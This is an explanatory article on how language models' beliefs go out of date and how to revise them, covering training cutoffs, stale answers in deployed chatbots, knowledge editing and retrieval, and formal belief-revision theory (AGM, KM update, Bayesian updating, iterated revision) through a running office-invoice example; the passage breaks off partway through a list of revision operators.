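# Keeping a trained model's beliefs about a changing world current and consistent

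## How a trained model's beliefs go out of date

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A company trains it on a very large collection of documents, and it can then answer questions about much of what they cover, such as who governs a country, which drug treats a disease, or how a piece of software works. After training stops, the world keeps changing, but the model still gives the answers that its training documents supported.

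Updating a model is harder than replacing a line in a reference book, because some facts depend on others. A new prime minister changes who signs a treaty, but not how many signatures it needs. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this kind of problem, called belief revision, since the 1980s, and they have formal rules for deciding which beliefs to give up. Engineers who work on language models began studying it later and developed their own methods.

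As a working definition, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, reasons from it and acts on it across different wordings and tasks. This leaves open whether models believe anything in the way people do.

### Weights, context and store

Most of what a model can say comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Facts are not stored there as separate, readable entries. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains how a model recalls a fact, using the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays". The model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information from earlier words to later ones, so that the model treats "Michael" and "Jordan" as the name of one person. Other layers combine this information and retrieve associations that training stored in the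 weights, including that this person plays basketball. This makes "basketball" a likely next word. The weights stop changing when training ends, and conversations with the model do not alter them.

The context is the text the model is reading now. It includes the user's question, any attached documents, the conversation so far and usually a system prompt, a set of instructions that a company places at the start. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model's context limit as a million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens. Text in the context can add to what the weights supply or take precedence over it, but only for that conversation.

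A store is anything outside the model that it can search or read, such as the web, a company's files, or notes it wrote in an earlier session. A store affects an answer only once some of its text enters the context. Unlike the weights, a store is something people can read and correct directly. For example, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a settings page, added in August, that lists everything Claude remembers about a user and lets the user edit or delete any item.

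### Training cutoffs

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data end. Anthropic also lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Fable 5.1, both fall in June 2026. Anthropic released the model on 1 September 2026 and will not retire it before 1 September 2027, when its weights will be about fourteen months out of date. The newest models have similar cutoffs. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four models in its latest line-up, and OpenAI lists 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra.

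A single cutoff date is also a simplification, because a model may be current on one kind of document and well behind on another. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) probed models with successive versions of the same sources to find what they call the effective cutoff. This date was often far from the one the developer reported, and it differed between sources within one training set.

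A model's own statement of its knowledge cutoff can be wrong. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that estimates the cutoff from answers to time-sensitive questions, estimated that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023. OpenAI had declared July 2024, and the model's own answer was September 2021. The model's refusal rate rose from 5.9% on questions about the period before the estimated cutoff to only 32.2% on questions about the period after it, so it still attempted about two thirds of the questions where its knowledge was poor.

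### Stale beliefs in deployed models

A stale belief is one that was true when the model acquired it and is no longer true. Willison (2026) gives an example in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. Anthropic's system prompt for Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison explains that without this statement the model would deny that Trump was president, because its training data was old and it confused the news with his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the statement for Opus 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026 and had learned the fact in training.

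CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a case that is harder to diagnose. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2024, replied "That didn't happen". Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Perplexity, an AI search service, also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot got it right. Wired called the errors expected behaviour for systems with a knowledge cutoff. Two days after the raid, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question and got the right answer, because this time ChatGPT searched the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed erratic decisions about when to search.

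Both diagnoses can be true. The weights were almost certainly out of date on both days, and on the second day a search added the news to the context. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer has an outdated belief.

Developers also try to limit errors from outdated beliefs by giving the model instructions. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) directs the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone from the present date. When asked about current officeholders, the model should give the latest name it has, say that this may be out of date and point to web search. The prompt also describes some events from June 2026 and states that Claude knows about them "only from this notice". According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these prompts apply to the company's own apps but not to the programming interface through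 which other firms build products, so those firms must supply the news themselves.

### An office agent and a new head of finance

Suppose a company has an agent that handles its invoices. An agent, in the engineering sense, is a language model that can act through software tools, for example by sending mail or filing a payment. Suppose too that its developer trained the model on company records up to the end of February. The agent believes that:

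1. Ana is head of finance.
2. The head of finance approves invoices above 10,000 euros.
3. Invoice 17 is for 12,000 euros.

It concludes that invoice 17 goes to Ana. On 1 March, with the invoice still waiting, Ben takes over as head of finance. A successful change to the agent's beliefs would have these results:

- **What changes:** Ben is head of finance, and invoice 17 now goes to Ben.
- **What stays:** the head of finance still approves invoices above 10,000 euros, and the invoice is still for 12,000.
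- **What stays true of the past:** Ana held the post in February, and an auditor who asks about February should still get Ana's name.

The agent can't tell everything from the news. Ana may have left the company or moved to a better job there, and the agent has no reason yet to believe either.

Contradictory beliefs are beliefs that cannot all be true together. The simplest case is an agent that names Ben when asked who runs finance but Ana when asked for the finance chief's address. Strictly, the agent holds neither belief under the working definition, because it doesn't assert either claim consistently across wordings. But belief in models is a matter of degree, and it is still useful to call the pair contradictory. Other contradictions involve more than two beliefs. For example, "Ben, and nobody else, is head of finance", "only the head of finance approves large invoices" and "Ana approves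 invoice 17, which is a large one" cannot all be true, although any two of them could be.

An agent's beliefs can be out of date but consistent, as when it has heard nothing about Ben and is wrong about finance. Contradictions tend to appear when the agent learns only part of the news, which happens easily when information is kept in three places. The weights still make Ana the more likely answer, the staff directory in the store lists Ben, and a note from February reads "large invoices go to Ana".

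### Agent, simulator or database

Who should notice and repair that clash depends on what sort of thing a language model is. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) sets out three views.

The model may be an agent in the philosopher's sense, with one set of beliefs that aims at truth. Developers first train models to predict text, then train them on human judgements of their answers, which to some extent rewards truthful and consistent claims. Some philosophers hold that this is enough for a model to have its own beliefs. If so, the norms of rational belief apply to the model, and once it has learned about Ben, it ought to redirect invoice 17 without further help. Its developers would have to give it a sound way to revise its beliefs, but they would not have to work out every consequence of each piece of news.

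A second possibility is that the model simulates the many authors whose text it learned from. Those authors disagreed, and on this view a belief belongs only to the author the model is imitating at the moment. A model continuing an email from February should write that Ana runs finance. Each simulated author would need to be consistent only with itself, and responsibility would seem to fall on whoever selects the author, through training or a system prompt. A change to the weights is hard to interpret because it is unclear whose belief about Ana it alters.

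Other researchers treat the model as a database that stores what people put into it and has no aim of its own, so they blame its contradictions on the people who built it. The dispute over the Maduro answers was also about who was responsible. Wired reminded users that chatbots may be out of date. The Tow Center objected that this shifts the burden to people who cannot tell when a search has failed to run, and that a company that advertises live search has sold a defective product when that happens.

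The choice of view affects how one reads an experiment. Hase and colleagues point out that when a change fails to spread to related answers, the cause may be the method used to make the change, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its tendency to imitate its training text. They add that learning to predict the next word in a fixed collection of text does not obviously teach a model to revise beliefs as the world changes, which is a difficulty for the agent view.

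Later evidence gives the agent view some support, at least for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models sixteen differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains, including kidney disease screening. They then tested whether one number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict held-out answers. This number predicted them well for highly capable models, with ranking scores between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Weaker models scored much lower. However, the main experiment tested coherence about single uncertain facts, not whether changing one belief affected others. A model could therefore do well on it but still fail to update related beliefs and send invoice 17 to Ana. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard,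 requiring a model to use a claim in related tasks, maintain it when challenged and represent it internally much as it represents true statements.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that training consists entirely of predicting tokens, so any beliefs a model has are about the statistics of tokens. On that account, "the agent believes that Ana is head of finance" describes only a pattern in the outputs, though the company would still need to change that pattern.

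Which entity holds the belief is also an open question. Beckmann and Butlin describe a shift away from the simulator picture, towards one in which later training and system prompts shape a single assistant character whose behaviour the model predicts by default. They think the strong candidates for holding beliefs include a single conversation, the character that appears in it, and the character that recurs across conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then sampled several probability estimates from each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a given case came from differences between lines of reasoning. Two conversations on identical weights can thus reach different beliefs from the same starting text. In the office, a conversation that contains the news about Ben may handle invoice 17 correctly while the next one begins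 again with Ana.

### Four ways to make the change

The company can try to correct its agent in four ways:

- **Knowledge editing** makes a small, targeted change to the weights that should alter one fact, here the name of the head of finance.
- **Further training** runs the model on new text, either real documents from March onwards (continued pretraining) or many generated documents that all presuppose Ben's appointment (synthetic document finetuning).
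- **Retrieval augmentation** fetches documents such as the current staff directory when a question comes in and places them in the context.
- **Maintaining a memory store** means correcting the notes that the agent writes during its work and reads back in later sessions.

Editing and further training change the weights, so their effects, good and bad, reach every later conversation. Retrieval and memory leave the old belief in the weights, so they work only if the right text reaches the context and overrides that belief.

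## Deciding which other beliefs must change: the AGM rules

Each of the four methods gives the agent new information, but none determines which old beliefs it should give up. The standard theory of how to decide this is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes their model as still the core of the field. The model describes what an ideally logical agent would do, so it is a standard for judging real systems rather than a program to run on them.

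### Expansion, contraction and revision

In AGM, a belief is a sentence in a formal language, and an agent's beliefs form a belief set, K. A belief set contains all its logical consequences, written Cn(K), so K = Cn(K). No real agent works all of these out, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read a belief set as what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has noticed. An agent that holds the three office beliefs is committed to "Ana approves invoice 17" even if nobody has asked about that invoice.

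A belief set can change in three ways:

- **Expansion**, K+φ, adds the sentence φ and removes nothing. Formally, K+φ = Cn(K ∪ {φ}).
- **Contraction**, K÷φ, removes φ and adds nothing. It must also remove enough other beliefs that φ no longer follows from the rest.
- **Revision**, K∗φ, adds φ and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

Expansion works well when the new sentence is consistent with the old beliefs. When it conflicts with them, the result is useless, because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. If an agent believes "Ana approves invoice 17" and simply adds "Ana does not approve invoice 17", it becomes committed to every sentence in its language.

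AGM sets out postulates, which are conditions that any rational revision should meet. The first six in this table are basic and the last two are supplementary. The symbol ∈ means "is in", ⊆ means "is contained in", and ∧ means "and".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗φ = Cn(K∗φ) | The new belief set contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | φ ∈ K∗φ | The agent accepts the new sentence. |
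| Inclusion | K∗φ ⊆ K+φ | The agent gains no belief beyond what follows from its old beliefs and the new sentence. |
| Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K∗φ = K+φ | If the new sentence contradicts nothing, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If φ is consistent, so is K∗φ | The agent does not end in contradiction unless the new sentence contradicts itself. |
| Extensionality | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then K∗φ = K∗ψ | The wording of the news makes no difference. |
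| Superexpansion | K∗(φ∧ψ) ⊆ (K∗φ)+ψ | Learning φ and ψ together yields nothing that the agent would not get by revising by φ and then adding ψ. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬ψ ∉ K∗φ, then (K∗φ)+ψ ⊆ K∗(φ∧ψ) | If ψ fits with the result of revising by φ, learning both together yields everything that the two steps would. |

Together, the supplementary postulates mean that compatible pieces of news have the same effect whether they arrive in one message or two. Success is the most controversial of the eight postulates because it requires the agent to believe whatever it is told, even by a doubtful source. AGM revision assumes that the news concerns an unchanged world. Katsuno and Mendelzon defined KM update for news that the world has changed.

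### What logic leaves open in the office

AGM builds revision out of the other two operations. The agent first makes room for the new sentence by contracting by its negation, and then adds the sentence. This is the Levi identity:

K∗φ = (K÷¬φ)+φ

All the difficulty is now in the contraction. Suppose someone tells the office agent that Ana does not approve invoice 17. Treat this for now as a correction: the agent was wrong about something, and nothing in the company has changed. The agent must stop believing that Ana approves the invoice, and that conclusion follows from its three beliefs together, so at least one of them has to go. Giving up any one is enough:

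| Belief given up | Beliefs kept | What follows once the agent adds the news |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is head of finance. | The approval rule and the amount | Ana is not head of finance. |
| The head of finance approves invoices above 10,000 euros. | Ana's post and the amount | The rule is wrong or has an exception. |
| Invoice 17 is for 12,000 euros. | Ana's post and the approval rule | The invoice is for some other amount. |

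Each of these results is consistent, and each requires the agent to give up one of its three starting beliefs. A person would probably doubt the belief about staffing first, but that would come from knowing about offices, not from a rule of logic. Hase and colleagues describe the same difficulty for language models. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. Hase and colleagues expect the problem to be common, because learning that an accepted fact is false usually leaves open many possibilities for what is true instead.

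AGM's name for the largest parts of K that do not imply φ is the remainders of K by φ, written K⊥φ. For the short list of three office beliefs, the remainders are the three pairs in the middle column of the table. A selection function, γ, then picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps only what they have in common:

K÷φ = ⋂γ(K⊥φ)

This is partial meet contraction, the main invention of the 1985 paper. If γ picks only the pair containing the rule and the amount, the agent gives up Ana's post. If γ also picks the pair containing Ana's post and the amount, the agent keeps only the amount. Once the agent adds the news, its beliefs imply that it was wrong about Ana's post or the rule, but not which.

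Alchourrón and colleagues proved that an operation is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies six basic postulates for contraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the corresponding result for revision, using the six basic postulates in the table above.

The match does not guarantee sensible behaviour. A belief set can be thought of as the possible worlds, or complete descriptions of how things might be, that the agent has not ruled out. Contracting by φ brings back some worlds where φ is false. If γ selects every remainder, every world where φ is false comes back. An agent told about a single invoice would then keep only that sentence and its consequences, forgetting everything else about the company. This operation satisfies all eight revision postulates. If γ selects a single remainder, only one world comes back. Once the agent adds the news, it has an opinion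 on every question its language can express, including questions on which it had none before. Some researchers have proposed further postulates that protect beliefs unrelated to the news.

### Entrenchment and the source of the ranking

A selection function can be as arbitrary as one likes. Gärdenfors proposed a more orderly basis, epistemic entrenchment, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent should be to give them up. Write φ ≤ ψ for "φ is at most as entrenched as ψ". The ranking has to meet five conditions:

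- It is transitive: if φ ≤ ψ and ψ ≤ χ, then φ ≤ χ.
- If φ implies ψ, then φ ≤ ψ, because an agent can't give up ψ and keep φ.
- "φ and ψ" ranks at least as high as one of its two parts.
- Sentences that the agent does not believe rank lowest.
- Only logical truths rank highest.

The ranking then determines every contraction. When φ is removed, a belief ψ survives exactly if "φ or ψ" ranks above φ. The rule excludes cases where φ is a logical truth, since no contraction can remove those.

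In the office example, suppose the company ranks Ana's post below both the approval rule and the invoice amount. "Ana approves invoice 17" is supported only by these three beliefs, so it can be given the same rank as the weakest of them, Ana's post. The agent then removes this sentence. "Ana approves invoice 17 or the approval rule holds" follows from the approval rule, so it ranks at least as high as the rule, and therefore above the sentence being removed. This means the agent keeps the rule, and it keeps the amount by the same reasoning. It has to drop Ana's post, because the three beliefs together imply the sentence being removed. Adding the news then gives the right answer, that Ana is not head of finance. If the company had ranked the invoice amount lowest, the same steps would have led the agent to conclude that the amount was wrong.

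Entrenchment rankings yield exactly those partial meet contractions whose selection function follows a transitive preference. The revisions defined from these contractions are the ones that also satisfy the supplementary postulates. An agent that obeys all eight postulates therefore behaves as if it had an entrenchment ranking, but the postulates do not determine which ranking it should have.

Gärdenfors advised giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and keeping laws of nature ahead of single facts. In the office this favours keeping the approval rule, which covers many invoices, but it doesn't decide between Ana's post and the amount. It could also mislead, since companies change their rules. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that the theory gives little help with obtaining a ranking from users, data or experts. The five conditions also imply that the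 agent can compare any two beliefs, and Almeida and Casals doubt that one fixed order can capture how importance varies with context. *Belief Revision* raises the possibility that such orderings reflect personal preferences. Whoever builds the office agent has to supply the ranking or a way to produce one.

### Belief sets and belief bases

A belief set is infinite, so no computer can store it sentence by sentence. A belief base is a finite list of sentences that the agent holds explicitly and from which it derives its other beliefs. The three office beliefs are a base, and "Ana approves invoice 17" is derived from them. When the base no longer implies a derived belief, the agent drops that belief without any further decision.

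Two belief bases can imply the same beliefs and still change differently when given the same new information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob holds the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her not to. An office agent is in Abe's position if its notes list "invoice 17 goes to Ana" as a separate entry. If someone corrects only the entry about Ana's job, the agent still sends her the invoice.

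Bases also allow a more direct method, kernel contraction. The program finds every minimal group of entries that implies the unwanted sentence, and removes at least one entry from each group. The three office beliefs form one such group. Suppose the agent also believes that Ana approves everything from a certain printing firm and that invoice 17 comes from that firm. These two beliefs form a second group, so the agent must remove at least one belief from each group, and there are six minimal ways to do this.

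Belief bases also let computer systems recover from contradictions. There is only one inconsistent belief set, the one that contains every sentence, so an agent that reaches it has lost all record of what it believed before. Inconsistent bases can still differ from one another. A store that names both Ana and Ben as the only head of finance is still a readable list, and a program can find the clash and delete one of the two entries. The program can therefore add news first and repair the list afterwards, which belief sets don't allow. Almeida and Casals add that a finite list is easier to compute with and lets a program treat explicit and derived beliefs differently. An agent's memory store is fairly close to a belief base if its notes are clear sentences, but a model's weights are not.

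### The dispute over recovery

The most disputed AGM postulate concerns contraction. Recovery requires that an agent who gives up a belief and then adds it back should regain everything it lost:

K ⊆ (K÷φ)+φ

This expresses the idea that an agent should give up as few beliefs as possible, and it suits some cases well. For example, someone who stops believing there is a dollar in their pocket, and then believes it again, seems to end up with the same beliefs they started with.

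Recovery gives bad results in other cases. Suppose you read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells you that the book is a novel, so you give up the belief that she had a child at all. Later a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. Recovery then restores your belief in both the son and the daughter, although your only evidence for them was a novel. In another example, you believe that George is a mass murderer, then give up the belief that he is a criminal at all. If you later learn that he is a shoplifter, recovery makes you believe again that he is a mass murderer.

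This happens because a belief set includes all the consequences of its beliefs. If you believe that Cleopatra had a son, your belief set also contains "if she had a child, she had a son". That conditional doesn't help to show that she had a child, so every remainder keeps it when you give up the belief that she did. If you later learn that she had a child, the conditional then implies that she had a son. The belief set doesn't record that the conditional came from the novel.

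Replacing recovery has proved hard. One alternative lets an agent drop a sentence only if that sentence contributes in some way to implying the one it is giving up. On belief sets, this seemingly weaker condition brings recovery back. Rott and Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, which avoids recovery but links unrelated beliefs. For example, a scholar may believe that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, there is at least one of these beliefs that she cannot give up without also losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the search for a plausible contraction without recovery on belief sets as still open.

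*Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) defends Recovery as entirely natural under its own interpretation of contraction, but accepts that Recovery may be open to question if contraction means an actual change of belief. An agent correcting its records is actually changing its beliefs, so the counterexamples matter for the office.

Belief bases avoid the problem. Suppose a base contains "the coin was tossed" and "the coin landed heads". If the agent removes the first sentence, it must also remove the second, since a coin that landed heads was tossed. Restoring the first sentence does not bring back the second, because the base contains no conditional that would restore it. A different postulate, relevance, guards against needless losses by allowing the agent to drop an entry only if keeping it would have helped to imply the sentence being removed.

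### Degrees of belief

AGM treats belief as all or nothing. Bayesian epistemology, the main alternative, gives each claim a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An agent's credences must follow the laws of probability, so the credences in a set of possibilities that cover every case and exclude one another must sum to 1. When the agent learns some evidence E, it changes its credences by conditionalization:

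Cr′(X) = Cr(X∩E) / Cr(E), provided that Cr(E) is not 0

Here Cr(X) is the old credence in X, Cr′(X) is the new one, and X∩E means that both X and E are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that the agent first sets its credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiplies its other credences by a common factor so that they again sum to 1.

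Suppose the office agent considers four possibilities and gives them the credences in the middle column. Assume Ana approves invoice 17 only if all three of the agent's beliefs are true.

| Possibility | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| All three beliefs are true | 0.90 | 0 |
| Only the belief about Ana's post is false | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Only the belief about the approval rule is false | 0.01 | 0.10 |
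| Only the belief about the amount is false | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The news that Ana does not approve the invoice rules out the top row. The probabilities of the other three rows sum to 0.10, so the agent multiplies each by ten to make them sum to 1. This lowers its credence in all three beliefs, so it doesn't have to choose one to give up. Its credence that Ana is head of finance falls most, from 0.94 to 0.40, while its credence in the approval rule falls from 0.99 to 0.90 and in the amount from 0.97 to 0.70.

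AGM needs only an order among beliefs, but for this precision conditionalization needs an exact probability for every possibility, and these probabilities must be perfectly consistent with each other. Both theories also assume an agent that sees every logical consequence of its beliefs. But the Bayesian agent can report how unsure it is, and Richard Jeffrey's modified rule lets it update on uncertain evidence. If the message raises the agent's credence that Ana does not approve the invoice only to 0.80, its credence that she is head of finance falls to 0.52 instead of 0.40.

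A common argument for the laws of probability involves betting. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that wins $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so someone who buys both loses $5 whatever happens. Critics reply that avoiding a sure loss is a practical reason to have coherent credences, and does little to show whether they are reasonable as beliefs.

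Standard conditionalization also has trouble where AGM revision is most useful, because it can never lower a credence of 1 and gives no result when the evidence had a credence of 0. An agent that was certain of all three office beliefs could not use it to respond to the news. According to Lin's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* (2022), the AGM axioms began as William Harper's and Levi's rules for changing a Bayesian agent's certainties, and others later reinterpreted them as rules for all-or-nothing belief.

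### The problem of background beliefs

The numbers in the middle column are inputs, as the entrenchment ranking was. Bayesians call these numbers priors and disagree about which ones are acceptable. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent set, while objective Bayesians also want the priors to be unbiased, which usually means spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to.

Unless one of these views allows only one prior, two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A second office agent might know of a company where heads of finance stay for decades and the payment rules change every few months. It would give a probability of 0.01 to a mistake about Ana's post and 0.06 to a mistake about the rule, and otherwise agree with the first agent. On hearing the same news, it would keep a credence of 0.90 that Ana is head of finance and lower its credence in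 the approval rule to 0.40.

Hase and colleagues call this the problem of background beliefs and illustrate it with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so seeing a green apple should support the claim about ravens. The amount of support depends on how many objects the observer has yet to see. If the apple is the last unseen object in the world, and every raven so far has been black, it proves the claim. If billions of other objects remain, it adds almost no support. Observers with different beliefs about the number of objects can therefore learn different amounts from the same apple.

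This makes it harder to judge a language model. When a model reaches a surprising conclusion after a change to its beliefs, it may have revised them badly, or the conclusion may be reasonable given its other beliefs. As of 2024, Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had taken a model's background beliefs into account. They recommend questioning the model or examining its internal activity to find out what those beliefs are before deciding that its reasoning went wrong.

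## Telling a correction from a change in the world

AGM revision assumes an unchanged world, but news about the office often reports a change. "Ben is head of finance" may mean that the agent was wrong about Ana, or that it was right and the company has since appointed someone new. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon clarified this distinction in their 1991 paper *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, where they argued that no single set of postulates suits every application. They kept "revision" for new information about a static world and used "update" for bringing a knowledge base into line with a world that has changed. "Increase Joe's salary by 5%" is an update, because it does not imply that the old figure was wrong. KM update is written ⋄.

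### Two ways of finding the nearest worlds

Both operations work on possible worlds. Write [K] for the worlds that the agent has not ruled out, and [φ] for the worlds where the news φ is true. Revision ranks all worlds by how plausible they are given the agent's beliefs as a whole, then keeps the best-ranked worlds where the news is true:

[K∗φ] = min([φ], ≤K)

KM update gives each world w a ranking of its own, ≤w, which puts w first and the other worlds after it according to how small a change would lead to them. The agent takes every world it considers possible, moves from it to the nearest world where the news is true, and pools the results:

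[K⋄φ] = the union of min([φ], ≤w) for every w in [K]

New information about an unchanged world can lead to a different conclusion than news of a change, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. An agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells it that there is a book on the table, it should revise its beliefs and conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells it that a visitor has since put a book on the table, it should update its beliefs, but it still cannot tell whether there is a magazine.

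| World the agent considered possible | After revision | After KM update |
|---|---|---|
| Book only | Book only | Book only |
| Magazine only | Ruled out | Book and magazine |

Revision keeps only the first world, because a book was already on the table there. KM update also includes the second world, but changes it by adding a book to the table. The magazine stays in that world because putting a book on a table does not remove a magazine.

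In this example, KM update violates the AGM postulate of vacuity, under which an agent keeps all its beliefs when the news is consistent with them. "There is a book on the table" is consistent with "not both", yet the agent stops believing "not both" after the update. Under the KM postulates, an agent is guaranteed to keep all its old beliefs only if it already believed the news.

Formally, the two theories are closer than this suggests. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) shows that most of their postulates coincide and that AGM revision strengthens two of the others. Bonanno sets aside the requirement to treat each world separately because he considers it a matter of interpretation. Peppas and colleagues had earlier shown that, for one fixed set of starting beliefs, the construction for update can reproduce the results of revision. An agent therefore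 can't determine which operation to use from the form of a message and has to know whether the world changed.

### Dates and kinds of change

Compare two messages that the office agent might receive in March:

| Question | "Ben took over on 1 March" | "Ana never held the post" |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs finance now? | Ben | Someone other than Ana |
| Who ran it in February? | Ana | Someone other than Ana |
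| Was Ana right to approve a large invoice in February? | Yes | No, if the approval rule is correct |
| Where does invoice 17 go? | To Ben | Nowhere until the agent learns who holds the post |

If Ben takes over finance from Ana and an agent replaces "Ana" with "Ben" in its records, it treats a change as a correction. It will send invoice 17 to the right person, but it will also tell an auditor that Ben ran finance in February, which makes Ana's valid approvals look improper. If Ana never ran finance and the agent records a change instead of a correction, her approvals will look valid when somebody ought to check them.

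Katsuno and Mendelzon's remedy was to attach a time to each sentence. "Ana is head of finance, February" and "Ben is head of finance, March" do not conflict, so the agent can keep both. The agent adds the second sentence when the job changes hands, and removes the first if it turns out to have been wrong. Friedman and Halpern (1999) argue in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* that revision can handle a changing world as long as the truth of each sentence does not change over time. For example, moving the block later does not affect whether "the block is on the table at time 0" is true. They prove that KM update, restated in dated sentences, meets every AGM requirement for revision except that the agent be able to rank any two possibilities against each other.

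Every change to an agent's beliefs needs a date and a kind (correction or change in the world), and after a change in the world the agent must keep the old fact as a fact about the past. The date must be when the fact changed, not when the agent heard about it. Friedman and Halpern show that KM update explains a surprising observation by the most recent change it can. Suppose the agent first hears on 10 April that Ben is head of finance. Without a date, it would place the appointment just before 10 April and accept a large invoice that Ana approved on 20 March. Dates also help when messages arrive out of order. If Carla succeeds Ben on 1 June and a delayed notice of Ben's appointment arrives on 5 June, an agent without dates may go back to believing that Ben is head of finance.

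Sometimes the agent has to work out for itself whether new information corrects a mistake or reflects a change in the world. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, describe someone who goes to bed believing that the lawn is dry and finds it wet in the morning. She revises her belief about the lawn, infers that it rained, and updates her other beliefs, so she now expects the road to be wet too. Similarly, an office agent that finds Ben's signature on a large approval could infer that Ben has taken over and redirect invoice 17. It could be wrong, since Ben may only have covered for Ana that day.

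Vague news causes a different problem. Suppose the company reorganises and announces that the head of finance is now either Ana or Ben. The agent already believes that Ana holds the post, so it also believes "Ana or Ben". Under the KM postulates it must then change nothing, so it remains sure of Ana. Some researchers avoid this by having the agent first forget everything that depends on the subject of the news. According to Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, forgetting first gives more sensible answers but tends to discard too much.

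A belief can also become doubtful when no news arrives. In one simple model, the probability that a fact still holds at time Δ after the agent last observed it is e^(−λΔ), where λ is the rate at which facts of that kind change. If λ is 0.25 a year for heads of finance, the agent's confidence that Ana still has the job should fall to 0.78 after one year and 0.37 after four. For the amount on an old invoice, λ is close to zero, so the agent's confidence should barely fall.

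### Several changes in a row

The AGM postulates cover one revision at a time. They put few constraints on how the agent ranks the remaining possibilities afterwards, although that ranking determines its next revision. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four postulates to govern that ranking. In the table, the agent hears ψ first and φ second.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
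| DP1 | If φ implies ψ, then (K∗ψ)∗φ = K∗φ | A more specific message makes the earlier one redundant. |
| DP2 | If φ implies ¬ψ, then (K∗ψ)∗φ = K∗φ | A message that contradicts the earlier one cancels it completely. |
| DP3 | If ψ ∈ K∗φ, then ψ ∈ (K∗ψ)∗φ | If φ alone would make the agent believe ψ, it still does so after ψ. |
| DP4 | If ¬ψ ∉ K∗φ, then ¬ψ ∉ (K∗ψ)∗φ | If φ alone would not make the agent reject ψ, it does not do so after ψ. |

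Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, explains how Darwiche and Pearl's postulates constrain the ranking of possible worlds. Revising by a sentence must not change the relative order of the worlds where the sentence is true, or of the worlds where it is false. It also must not lower a world where the sentence is true relative to one where it is false.

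DP2 can make an agent forget too much. Suppose the office agent believes that invoice 17 is for 12,000 euros and has no belief about its due date. It receives a correction that the invoice is for 15,000 euros and is due in May, then a second message confirming that the amount was 12,000 after all. The second message contradicts the first taken as a whole, so DP2 returns the agent to its original beliefs, and it forgets the due date even though nobody withdrew it.

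If the amount and the due date arrive as separate messages, the result depends on the operator, the particular method of revision:

- **Natural revision** moves only the best-ranked worlds where the news is true to the top. On hearing "due in May", the agent promotes the world with 15,000 euros due in May. It does not reorder the worlds with 12,000 euros, so it loses the due date when the amount goes back to 12,000.
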